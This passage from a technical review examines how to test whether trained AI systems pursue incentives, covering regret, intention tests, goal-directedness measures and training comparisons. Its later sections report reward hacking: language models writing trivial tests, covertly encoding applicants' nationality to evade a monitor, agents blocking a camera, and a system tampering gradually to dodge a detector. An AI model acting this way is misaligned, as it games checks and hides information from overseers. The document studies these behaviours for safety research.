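An incentive analysis of a changed environment normally gives one optimal decision. To use that decision to predict what a trained system will do, the analyst has to assume that the system's internal model matches their own, even for cases that neither has seen. An analyst who can't defend that assumption should report the range of possible decisions instead.

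### Whether real systems are general enough

Carey makes several objections to using the 2024 theorem for incentive analysis. Real systems can't respond well to every change in their environment, so they don't always have a causal model. Where they do, it may be spread across thousands or millions of weights, where designers and overseers can't access it. The theorem also yields only a model that predicts the results of interventions, which isn't enough for the same-case comparisons that define response, control and impact incentives.

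*World Models in Pieces* (2026) partly answers the objection about generality. It also assumes that general agents don't perform equally well on all tasks, and it certifies an agent's model one transition at a time, where a transition is the step from one state to another after a given action. For each transition, it picks out the goals whose best attainable success depends only on that transition's probability. An agent that does well on those goals has an accurate model of that transition, however badly it does elsewhere. The paper also favours requiring low failure rates on short goals over allowing higher ones on very long goals. This gives incentive analysts a more attainable target. To study polarisation, they would need the recommender to be competent on goals that involve the polarising post's effect on opinion, and its ability to recommend recipes wouldn't matter.

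The extraction procedures of Richens and colleagues avoid the difficulty with weights because they use only the agent's choices. They are practical for a small environment. With 20 states and five actions there are 2,000 possible transitions, and about seven questions for each would locate the switch among 100 attempts. But the agent has to accept goals as input, and an ordinary recommender has no input for them. A language model does accept goals in words, so an observer could at least pose the bets, although its answers to these artificial questions may be a poor guide to what it does in ordinary use.

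The objection about comparing the same case under two interventions still applies. Carey suggests adding independence assumptions or finding definitions of incentives that are easier to test, and checking whether leading systems have causal models at all.

### Estimating regret

All of these results need a number for how far the system falls short, and somebody has to measure it. Richens and colleagues could calculate regret exactly, because they had generated the environment and could compute the optimal policy. Outside a simulator the optimum is unknown, but an analyst can bracket it:

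1. List the changes in the environment that the conclusion depends on, and decide which variables each one affects.
2. Measure the system's average utility under each change, letting it adapt only in the ways it could in use.
3. Train or find the best rival for each changed environment. The rival's lead, if it has one, is a lower limit on the system's regret.
4. Calculate what a decision-maker with an unfair advantage could earn, such as extra information or extra actions. Its lead over the system is an upper limit on regret.
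5. Report the worst case as well as the average.

Suppose a recommender shows the polarising post with probability 0.9 and earns 0.545. If the best rival earns 0.548, the recommender's regret is at least 0.003. A recommender that could see which users are susceptible would earn 0.60, so the regret is at most 0.055. The true regret is 0.005. The upper limit is correct but useless here, because it doesn't exclude a policy that never shows the polarising post, which has a regret of 0.05. An upper limit helps only if it is below the regret of the policies that the analyst wants to exclude, so its usefulness depends heavily on the advantage chosen in step 4.

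Measuring such small differences takes a lot of data. Two click rates near 0.5 need about 20,000 users each to bring the standard error of their difference down to 0.005. A smaller sample can also make a poor policy look better than its rival, which gives a negative regret estimate. The analyst should then collect more data rather than record the regret as zero.

Repeating the measurement across changed environments multiplies the work, because each environment has its own optimum. The recommender above has a regret of 0.005 when half of users are susceptible, but the same policy has a regret of 0.09 when nobody is. Low regret before a change therefore does not show that regret will be low afterwards.

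The number of changes also grows quickly with the number of variables. Under the 2024 theorem, a yes-or-no variable can stay as it is, become always yes, become always no, or swap its values, so ten such variables give 4<sup>10</sup>, or about a million, combinations before any mixing. An analyst can test a random sample, but even if all 50 changes in a sample stay within the limit, up to about 6% of the rest could still exceed it, at 95% confidence. Those might be the changes that matter, such as ones that make a stop request common.

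The approach is also somewhat circular. An analyst needs a causal model of the environment to know the optimum in every changed environment, but the theorem was supposed to supply that model. This is harmless in a simulator, where the analyst has the true model and is testing whether the agent has learned it. With real users, the company can make only a few changes, often only small ones, so it has to assume that the regret limit holds for all the others. This assumption is weaker than optimality, and an analyst can state the limit as a number and work out which conclusions would fail if it were twice as large.

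## Testing what a trained policy is aiming at

An analyst who can't bound a system's regret can still examine the policy that training produced. Researchers have proposed tests of whether a system acts in order to bring about a particular outcome, and measures of how closely its behaviour fits the pursuit of a goal. Neither approach assumes that the policy is optimal, although some of the arguments for trusting the results rely on optimality.

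### Guaranteeing the outcome

Suppose Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) bases its definition of intention on this idea. An agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that other action just as good for the agent. In another example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He wouldn't light the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he would still light it if the car were certain to burn anyway. He therefore intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car.

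The formal version compares a policy π with an alternative π′ from a reference set, which lists the policies the agent could have followed instead. Policy π intentionally causes the outcomes of some variables Y, in some settings W of the background variables, if

E<sub>π</sub>[U] ≤ E<sub>π′</sub>[U, with Y as it would be under π in the settings W]

and no smaller choice of Y or W satisfies the inequality. The left side is what the policy earns. The right side is what the alternative would earn if it got the outcomes of Y for free.

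Y can include several variables because an agent may act for several reasons at once. Alice might donate to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, but keep her money if donating achieved only one of these. Requiring the smallest choice of Y excludes side effects, such as receiving the charity's newsletter. The settings matter because an agent may cause an outcome in some cases and only benefit from it in others. A video recommender gets credit when a user falls asleep with the app running, but it doesn't intend that outcome if it can't influence who falls asleep. Under the earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, the recommender does intend it, because a sleeping user is the best outcome it could hope for.

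By this definition too, the recommender that always shows the polarising post intends to polarise users, but only the susceptible ones, since guaranteeing the opinions of the others changes nothing. If the polarising post is more clickable in itself, polarisation is a side effect.

The test's result can depend on the reference set. The next table uses the original click formula, where p is again the probability of showing the polarising post.

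| Policy tested | It earns | Alternative | Alternative earns | Alternative earns with the tested policy's opinions guaranteed | Intends to polarise, relative to this alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 0.55 | p = 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | Yes |
| p = 0.2 | 0.51 | p = 0 | 0.50 | 0.53 | Yes |
| p = 0.2 | 0.51 | p = 1 | 0.55 | 0.43 | No |
| p = 0 | 0.50 | p = 1 | 0.55 | 0.40 | No |

In the last two rows the alternative is already better, so it is attractive without any guarantee. If the reference set contains both p = 0 and p = 1, the policy with p = 0.2 counts as intending to polarise under the definition of Ward and colleagues, which requires only one suitable alternative. It does not count under Carey's definition, which requires the intent to hold against every alternative in the set. An analyst should therefore report the reference set with the verdict, and has good reason to limit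 the set to policies the system could realistically have ended up with.

The graphical criterion for intention is the same as for an instrumental control incentive. Here too the proof covers every policy, so a missing path rules out intention even for a badly trained system. But the diagram must show the world as the agent believes it to be. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with an old example from philosophy, in which Louis, on his way to kill his uncle, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He didn't intend that death, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. Conversely, a recommender that wrongly treats polarised users as more likely to click can intend to polarise them even if the true diagram has no path from opinion to clicks.

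### The behavioural test

An auditor rarely knows what a system believes, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural definition. It says that a system intends an outcome if its policy changes when someone guarantees that outcome. An auditor can apply this definition without knowing the system's utility. Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree for a system that finds an optimal policy under every intervention and departs from the alternative policy only for strictly higher utility. For other systems, a change in behaviour shows that the guarantee affected the system's policy, but the reason may not be intention.

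The researchers first apply the test to the CoinRun agents described earlier. They put a coin directly in front of each agent, which more or less guarantees that the agent can get it. The agent that had always found coins at the end of the level kept heading for the end, so by this test getting the coin was not its reason for going there. The agent trained with coins in varied places stopped heading for the end, so by the same test it had intended to get the coin. The negative result for the first agent shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself. A full test would have to try every combination of outcomes, which the researchers consider infeasible.

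They then tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023, by changing its prompts:

- A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin. The model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. The researchers read this as evidence that it had intended to get the user to seek help.
- Developers' instructions told the model to make the user say "banana". It hinted at yellow fruit until the user mentioned a banana, and then stopped. When the user mentioned an apple instead, it went on hinting.
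- When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", the model steered towards "monkey" first and moved on to "banana" once it had succeeded.
- A user asked for an English translation of French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and the model translated them. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", it refused.

Taken literally, the last result means that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it changed its behaviour once that outcome was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. The model may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or the name may have shifted its balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. The same doubt applies to the aspirin example, because an ambulance on its way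 also suggests that the emergency is real.

These demonstrations showed one exchange for each condition, and a model's replies vary between runs. If GPT-4 recommended aspirin in 30% of its replies regardless of what the user wrote about ambulances, a single pair of replies would still show the reported change 21% of the time.

For a language model that runs the recommender, an analyst could carry out the test as follows:

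1. Record which post the model shows in ordinary conditions, over many runs.
2. Guarantee the outcome. Tell the model that half of its users already hold polarised opinions and that no post will change anybody's mind.
3. Run a control that raises the subject without guaranteeing anything, for instance by telling the model that posts sometimes polarise users. If behaviour changes here too, the wording may be the cause.
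4. Prevent the outcome. Tell the model that its users are not polarised and that no post will change that.
5. Check that the model can react at all, by telling it that the neutral post now gets far more clicks than the polarising one. If it doesn't switch, the other results mean nothing.

The fourth step comes from a second kind of intent that Carey defines, called subtractive intent to distinguish it from the usual additive kind. The test for subtractive intent is whether the policy would do as badly as the worse one if it lost its influence on the outcome. The two kinds can give different results, as the following table shows for three click formulas.

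| Click rate | Polarising and neutral post, normally | With half of users polarised whatever they see | With nobody polarised whatever they see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 + 0.3·O − 0.1·D | 0.55 and 0.50 | 0.55 and 0.65: switches | 0.40 and 0.50: switches |
| 0.5 + D·(0.3·O − 0.1) | 0.55 and 0.50 | 0.55 and 0.50: stays | 0.40 and 0.50: switches |
| 0.5 + 0.05·D | 0.55 and 0.50 | 0.55 and 0.50: stays | 0.55 and 0.50: stays |

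In the second row, polarised users click more only on polarising posts. The post is worthwhile to the system only because it polarises users, yet the system would have no reason to switch to another post if polarised opinions were guaranteed. An analyst who ran only the second step would therefore wrongly class the polarisation as a side effect.

### How strongly behaviour points to a goal

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), from MacDermott and colleagues, measures how much better an observer predicts a policy by supposing that it pursues a given utility than by supposing that it acts at random. The observer needs a prediction for agents of every level of competence. For each expected utility that some policy can attain, the method therefore takes the most random policy that attains it, so that the prediction assumes nothing about the agent beyond its competence. When there is a single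 decision, these policies choose option d with probability proportional to

exp(β · E[U | d]).

The number β represents competence. At β = 0 the choice is random, a large positive β almost always gives the best option, and a negative β favours the worst. The observer picks the β that best predicts the policy under study, scoring each prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the agent did. MEG is this score minus the score of a random guess:

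MEG = max<sub>β</sub> E<sub>π</sub>[ln π<sub>β</sub>(D)] − ln(1/n),

where n is the number of options.

In the worked example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is on its left or right and heads for it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. With β = ln 2, the formula gives the cheese side a weight of 2 and the other side a weight of ½, so it predicts the correct 80%. This prediction scores 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess scores ln ½ = −0.69, so MEG, the difference, is 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese is perfectly predictable, so the prediction scores 0 and MEG is 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

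A recommender that shows the polarising post 80% of the time also has a MEG of 0.19 with respect to clicks. The best-fitting β is about 28 instead of 0.69 because the posts differ by only 0.05 clicks, but rescaling the utility doesn't change the score. One can read 0.19 as the average evidence from one decision, so ten posts would typically favour the click-seeking explanation over coin-tossing by about 7 to 1 (e<sup>1.9</sup> is about 7).

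A recommender that shows the polarising post 20% of the time also scores 0.19, because a β of −28 predicts it just as accurately and the definition allows negative values. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely it is that the policy's result is an accident, and reliably getting few clicks is as unlikely as reliably getting many. For readers who would rather treat such a policy as directed against clicks, they propose multiplying the score by the sign of E<sub>π</sub>[U] − E<sub>random</sub>[U], where E<sub>random</sub>[U] is 0.525 in this example.

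| Probability of the polarising post | Earns | MEG | MEG with the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.525 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.69 |

The paper uses the unsigned version for simplicity, but testing whether a trained recommender follows its incentive requires the signed one.

### What the score depends on

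With only two posts and no information about users, MEG can't identify the policy's goal. Any utility that favours one post over the other, whether it rewards clicks, polarised users or long posts, predicts the 80% policy equally well and gives a score of 0.19. The score can help distinguish between goals only when they lead to different behaviour.

Suppose the recommender can see which users are susceptible. The next table scores two policies against four hypotheses about what they might be pursuing. The first column assumes the utility is clicks. The others use a version of MEG for unknown utilities, which searches a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the policy's decisions.

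| Policy | Clicks | Any utility on opinion | Any utility on the click rate | Any utility on the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarising post to susceptible users only | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Polarising post to everyone | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The first policy is optimal for clicks. The second is a poor fit for that aim, because it shows the polarising post to users who would click more on the neutral one. It better fits the aim of polarising people, although that aim doesn't predict which post it will show to users whom no post can polarise. A policy that shows everyone the same post perfectly fits a preference for that post, as MacDermott and colleagues warn. Every deterministic policy is maximally directed at its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little.

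The third column of scores shows the effect of choosing too broad a class of utilities. An absurd utility that assigns high values to click rates of 0.70 and 0.40 but a low value to 0.50 predicts the second policy perfectly. The paper avoids the most extreme cases by leaving the system's actions out of the variables, and mentions penalising complicated utilities as an alternative. An analyst should choose the variables and the class before looking at the behaviour.

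Two theorems help with the choice. MEG is zero for every policy if the decision can't affect the utility, which agrees with the results on missing paths. And if one variable blocks every path from the decision to another, the first variable scores at least as high as the second. If posts affected clicks only by changing opinion, for example, a search over utilities on opinion would score at least as high as one over utilities on clicks, so the analyst could look for the aim in opinion alone. The first policy can score 0.69 for clicks and only 0.35 for opinion because there is a direct arrow from post to clicks.

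### Computing it

For longer tasks, the method finds the most random policy at each level of competence by working backwards from the last step. It uses a version of standard planning in which the agent is more likely to choose better actions but doesn't always do so. Algorithm 1 then adjusts β according to the gap between what the real policy earns and what the predicted one earns. For the recommender with p = 0.8, if the search starts at β = 0, the predicted policy earns 0.525 and the real one 0.54. The algorithm therefore raises β until the predicted policy also earns 0.54, at a β of about 28. The search has a single peak, so it can't stop in the wrong place. Algorithm 2 handles unknown utilities by adjusting a neural network that represents the utility along with β. It may settle on a local peak, so its result is only a lower bound.

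MacDermott and colleagues tested both measures in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner. It earns 10 in the top right corner, loses 10 on the cliff squares between the two corners and loses 1 anywhere else, and wind sometimes blows it towards the cliff. In one experiment they varied the share of steps in which the policy acted at random. MEG for the true reward fell from 2.4 at 10% to 0.2 at 50% and almost zero at 80%. MEG for an unknown utility over states fell from 26.1 to 2.9 and then 0.1 at the same shares.

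The other experiment used optimal policies and widened the goal from one square to four. MEG for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and 16.8, then rose slightly to 18.9. When many policies do well, a policy's success is weaker evidence that it is aiming at the goal. MEG for an unknown utility stayed between 32 and 35, because the policies always went to the nearest goal squares and a utility that rewarded only those squares predicted them well. For the single square, it was lower than MEG for the true reward (34.3 against 37.8), presumably because Algorithm 2 had not found the best utility.

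These scores far exceed 0.69 because MEG adds up over decisions. The maximum is the sum of ln n over all decisions, so scores from tasks of different lengths aren't comparable unless the analyst divides each score by its maximum. The score falls from 37.8 for an optimal policy to 2.4 for one with 10% random steps, which suggests that a few random actions can remove most of the score where mistakes have serious consequences.

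The analyst must be able to run various policies in the environment, since records of past behaviour aren't enough. Small samples also give unreliable estimates of the score. A recommender with p = 0.8 will typically show 14 to 18 polarising posts in 20, which gives estimates from 0.08 to 0.37. With 2,000 posts the range is about 0.18 to 0.21. The score applies only to the situations where the analyst measured it, and two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference takes them to different parts of the environment.

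### How many goals a policy would suit

MEG needs at least a class of candidate goals. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask instead whether a policy looks like the product of any goal at all. Their measure compares two ways of generating a policy: picking one at random, and picking a random reward function and then a policy that is optimal for it. The goal-directedness of a policy is the ratio

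G = P(policy | random reward) / P(policy | random choice).

A robot in one of two rooms can stay or cross to the other, and each room has a random reward. Four fixed policies are possible. The optimal policy goes to the better room and stays there. The two policies that settle in one room therefore each have probability ½ under the first method and ¼ under random choice, which gives G = 2. The policies of always crossing and never crossing have G = 0, because neither is optimal when the rewards differ.

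Nobody can list every reward function in a realistic environment, so the researchers train a classifier to guess which method produced a policy. If the classifier assigns probability q to the random reward, G equals q / (1 − q). In the robot example, q is ⅔ for a policy that settles. Their variants give more weight to sparse rewards, which attach to only a few states, and count nearly optimal policies as well as optimal ones.

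For the recommender with two posts and no information about users, the ratio G is 1 for both "always polarising" and "always neutral". A random reward is as likely to favour one post as the other, so neither policy is evidence of a goal. MEG is 0.69 for both policies because it counts reliability as evidence, whereas G depends on whether the policy shows a pattern that goals tend to produce.

In 10,000 random environments with ten states, how often a policy stayed in the same state was the best clue that it had come from a reward. The researchers also fine-tuned copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, some using every word fragment of the answer as feedback and others using one or ten chosen at random. On a second set of problems, a classifier that read the models' internal activity correctly ranked the copies by how sparse their feedback had been. This result shows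 that sparse feedback detectably changes a network's internal activity, but not that models trained on it pursue goals.

### Unwilling or unable

MEG and the ratio can both give a low score to a system that is trying hard and failing. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses the capabilities it has:

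GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with its capabilities − random performance).

A GD of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and a GD below 0 means it does worse than chance. Suppose a recommender shows the polarising post 60% of the time and earns 0.53, against 0.525 for random choice. If it answers correctly 84% of the time when asked only which post gets more clicks, it could earn 0.542, so its GD is about 0.3. If it answers correctly only 60% of the time, it could earn no more than 0.53, so its GD is 1. The behaviour and the regret are the same in both cases, but only the first system could do better with the abilities it has.

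The experiments used a simulated world of blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and it could measure them as often as it liked with a tool that had an error of about 10%. The researchers tested its measuring ability separately by asking it only to estimate a block's height. They then ran 10,000 simulations of how good a tower it would build with estimation errors of the size they had found. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of similar height, carrying out such a plan despite disturbances, and doing all of this together.

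The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs per task. Most models didn't use their full abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when finding a block's height was a step towards building a tower than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models ranked similarly on goal-directedness across tasks, but this ranking differed from their ranking by performance.

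Long conversations didn't explain most of the shortfall, because the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps within one conversation. Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better when told to "really go for it", though still well short of its abilities, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse. These models are now old, and the researchers had to leave out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies.

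The method assumes that a model can work out how the steps fit together and that a short task needs less motivation than a long one. It also measures only how the model pursues the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained the model to be brief, for example, and stopping after one measurement would serve that goal instead. A low GD is therefore evidence that the model isn't using its full capabilities to pursue the prompt's goal, but the model may still be pursuing a different one.

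Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also examine how the model represents its surroundings. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate grids with walls, and trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions got only about 70% of squares right, but usually placed the model and its target within two squares of their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the reconstructed one, so many of the errors seem to be sensible moves based on an inaccurate representation of the grid.

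The evidence for that reading is incomplete. The real grid predicted the model's moves better overall than the reconstructed one, and a move can be correct according to a mistaken map by chance. When the researchers edited the model's internal activity, its behaviour changed only if they edited every layer at once, so they haven't shown that the model acts on the decoded map.

One of their behavioural tests resembles the test for intention. When a locked door blocked the way, GPT-OSS-20B always fetched the key. A system that collected the key only to open the door would ignore it once the door was removed, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. The researchers suspect that it has learned to associate keys with progress in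 games.

A model can also pursue the goal in its prompt too single-mindedly. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested agents that operate a computer on tasks that were unsafe, contradictory or impossible, such as creating a 20,000 GB swap partition. On average, the agents showed an intention to continue with the task in 80.8% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rates, at 65.5% and 63.3%. A model that puts too little effort into measuring blocks may still carry out an instruction that it should question, so a goal-directedness score from one kind of task is a poor guide to behavior on the other.

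### Choosing a test and reading a null result

According to *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Behavioural tests depend on the researcher's formal definition of goals and agents, and tests of a model's internals depend on how the researcher interprets its states. *Math for AI safety* (2026) also treats precise definitions of goals and beliefs as unfinished work. The recommender that shows everybody the polarising post supports the objection, since its MEG is 0.05, 0.35 or 0.69 depending on the variables and utilities chosen. But once the analyst has stated those choices, the score follows from the behaviour, and anyone can check whether the proposed goal keeps predicting new behaviour. Others can therefore test a report that the recommender "has a MEG of 0.35 for opinion, allowing any utility on opinion", but not a report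 that it "is goal-directed".

The choice between tests depends on the question and on what the system allows.

| Question | Test | What the analyst needs | What else a null result can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the system act in order to cause this outcome? | Guarantee the outcome, then prevent it | A system that can react while it runs, or a model of its beliefs | It can't react, didn't believe the guarantee, or had several reasons |
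| How well does this goal predict its behaviour? | MEG, with the sign | The ability to run policies in the environment | Wrong variables, too narrow a class of utilities, or too few decisions |
| Does the policy look like the product of any goal? | Xu and Rivera's ratio | Many sampled policies and a classifier | The situation is too simple for goals to leave a pattern |
| Is the system holding back? | GD | A task that divides into separately testable steps | It is using all of its limited ability, or the analyst has underestimated that ability |

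For a recommender with a fixed p, guaranteeing polarised opinions changes nothing, because the program can't detect the guarantee. The test therefore can't distinguish a policy that training selected for its effect on opinion from one that an engineer wrote by hand. Only Ward and colleagues' first definition applies, and it requires the analyst to supply a model of the system's beliefs. A null result is more informative for a language model that reads the guarantee, but how informative depends on the number of runs. If the model shows the polarising post in all 20 runs under the guarantee, its true rate of switching could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

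A low MEG is a lack of evidence for the goal, which, as MacDermott and colleagues stress, doesn't show that the goal is absent. The recommender that polarises everyone scores only 0.05 for clicks if the analyst assumes it can tell which users are susceptible. If it can't, its policy is the best available to it and scores 0.69. Before treating the low score as a sign of some other aim, the analyst should test whether the system can identify susceptible users when that is its only task.

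## Training with and without the suspected incentive

An analyst who controls training can test for a suspected incentive by training two systems that differ only in whether the causal path behind it is open, then comparing what they do. Neither system has to be optimal. If both have the same learner, starting point and amount of training, and their behavior differs by more than it does between repeated training runs of one system, the path caused the difference. Tests on a finished policy can't show whether training would have produced the same policy without the incentive. The result of the comparison applies only to that training procedure, but that is usually the one the analyst cares about.

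### A recommender that learned to polarise

As described earlier, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans use this kind of comparison in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* to define when a recommender exploits user tampering. They also simulate a recommender that repeatedly makes recommendations to one user and has a record of past posts and clicks, but not of the user's preferences.

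In the simulation, each user receives 30 posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Seeing a right-wing post makes left-wing users more likely, on average, to click on left-wing posts, up to a ceiling of 75%. The reverse is true of right-wing users, and centrists don't change. Showing the strongly left-wing user a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one therefore loses 0.3 clicks on average. With 20 posts to come, the recommender makes up for this loss if the post raises the probability of a left-wing click by 0.015.

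The trained recommender behaved as this arithmetic suggests. It began with mostly centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the user's leanings. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing posts in the second quarter and mostly left-wing posts after that. It did the reverse with right-wing users and gave centrists what they already liked. The pattern recurred each time the researchers retrained the recommender and also appeared with more extreme users who were not included in training.

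Kasirzadeh and Evans compared this recommender with two simple rules. One picked sources at random. The other picked at random for the first ten posts and then stayed with the source that had the best record, and it earned about as many clicks as the trained recommender. But neither rule is the comparison that their own definition requires. The second rule also polarises people, because it shows a left-wing user about three right-wing posts in its random phase. To make the required comparison, they only needed to switch off the effect of posts on preferences and retrain. A right-wing post shown to a known left-wing user would then just lose clicks, so the recommender would presumably have avoided it. That is a strong argument, but the researchers didn't train this version of the system.

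They used a basic form of Q-learning because it provably converges to the optimal policy. They explain that the neural-network version common in industry might have settled on a good policy that did not tamper with users. The simulation is therefore good evidence that the optimal policy tampers, but much weaker evidence that a commercial system would learn to tamper.

### Closing the path in the training signal

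Outside a simulator, it is hard to stop posts from changing opinions, but engineers can change which consequences the training rewards. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues did this for a system that can tamper with its own feedback in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020).

The experiments took place in a simulated 3D world where an avatar collects apples. The world stores the learner's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the avatar can push or throw. In the version called approval, a simulated supervisor scores each action for its long-term usefulness, and the learner maximises the score for the current step only. An action can still affect its own score by moving the blocks. Decoupled approval prevents this by drawing two actions independently from the policy. The avatar carries out one, the supervisor scores the other, and the learner updates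 on that score.

Suppose, for example, that a supervisor gives the neutral post a score of 1 and the polarising post 0, but showing the polarising post adds 2 to whatever score the system is recording at that moment. If the recommender is scored on the posts it shows, the neutral post gets 1 and the polarising post gets 2, so the recommender learns to show the polarising post. With decoupling, and a policy that shows each post half the time, the extra 2 is added to each post's score half the time, so the scores average 2 for the neutral post and 1 for the polarising one. The neutral post stays ahead by 1 however often the recommender shows the polarising post.

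This protection works only if tampering adds the same amount to every score. Suppose showing the polarising post raised only the scores of polarising posts. Both posts would then average 1 when the policy showed the polarising post half the time, and the polarising post would average more than the other if the policy showed it more often than that. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic forms of tampering violate this assumption.

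"Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval" defines two kinds of incentive for a learning algorithm. A convergence incentive is about the policy that training approaches in the limit, and an update incentive is about the direction in which each step pushes the policy. For decoupled policy gradients, a method that adjusts action probabilities directly, the paper proves that the average update from any policy is the same as it would be with untampered scores. Where it holds, this result covers policies that are far from optimal.

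The next table gives their results in a task where the avatar can earn the most by collecting small apples before a large one. An episode counts as tampered with if the stored feedback ever differs from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, rewards stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
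| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, protected rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The cleanest comparisons are between approval and decoupled approval, because the supervisor, learner and horizon are the same. Closing the path cut tampering from 18% to 6% with one learner and from 26% to 12% with the other. The larger fall from the ordinary system's 78% combines two changes, because the approval systems also receive a different kind of feedback. In the last row, a system that gained nothing by moving the blocks still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, so 6% is the accidental rate to compare the others against.

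Uesato and colleagues also tried leaving the path open and penalizing its use. They trained a detector that caught every tampering episode by an earlier system, then deducted reward and ended the episode whenever the detector fired. The new system learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and tampered in 84% of episodes. This failure is easier to predict from the diagram than from the detector's test record, because the penalty left the path from the blocks to the reward in place.

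The researchers ran most versions only twice. Repeated runs usually differed by less than 3 percentage points in tampering, so chance is an unlikely explanation of the gaps between versions. But two runs of each version are too few for a statistical test that treats each run as one observation.

### MONA's three environments

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues similarly compared ordinary reinforcement learning of language models with MONA, which closes the path through later states. In the first two environments, both methods used the same supervision and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also trained the first.

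In the programming environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten tests for a problem and then writes code. Another model checks that the tests are valid and correct, but not that they cover the problem. The code earns reward for passing the tests, so the predicted hack is to write correct but trivial ones. Over ten training runs, models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned this hack, earning high reward but performing poorly on separate, thorough tests. Models trained with MONA earned less reward and did better on the thorough tests. Models in both arms tried the hack during training, so a lack of exploration doesn't explain the difference.

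The second environment involves loan applications. The model first summarises an application, with a monitor penalising any mention of the applicant's nationality, and then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. The rewarded decision always matches nationality but matches the applicant's finances only 70% of the time, so the model can earn more reward by covertly encoding nationality in the summary. Both the MONA system and the ordinarily trained one learned to avoid the penalty almost completely. MONA scored roughly as high as possible without using nationality, and the ordinary system scored higher. Swapping the nationalities in the applications sharply lowered the ordinary system's score but not MONA's. In one example, the ordinary system described identical finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

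The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can push in two boxes and get the reward twice. Agents trained to be fully short-sighted didn't block the camera, while those trained with longer horizons did so more often. Longer horizons also made up for errors in the approval, so the horizon affects competence as well as reward hacking.

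The diagram's prediction depends on how the overseer produces the approval. One variant of the loan task replaced the rating of the summary with the result of a loan decision that a frozen copy of the model made from the summary. The hack came back, as the system learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, which swayed the frozen copy's decision. Approval produced this way creates a path from the summary through the decision to the training signal, and a diagram with approval as a single box does not show that path.

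MONA can't discover good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues' example is the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which baffled expert players and turned out to be brilliant. They prove that MONA would find the optimal policy if the overseer could value every state perfectly, which real overseers often can't. They also prove that it does at least as well as an expert if approval is based on how well that expert would expect to do. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, for which they considered monitoring enough.

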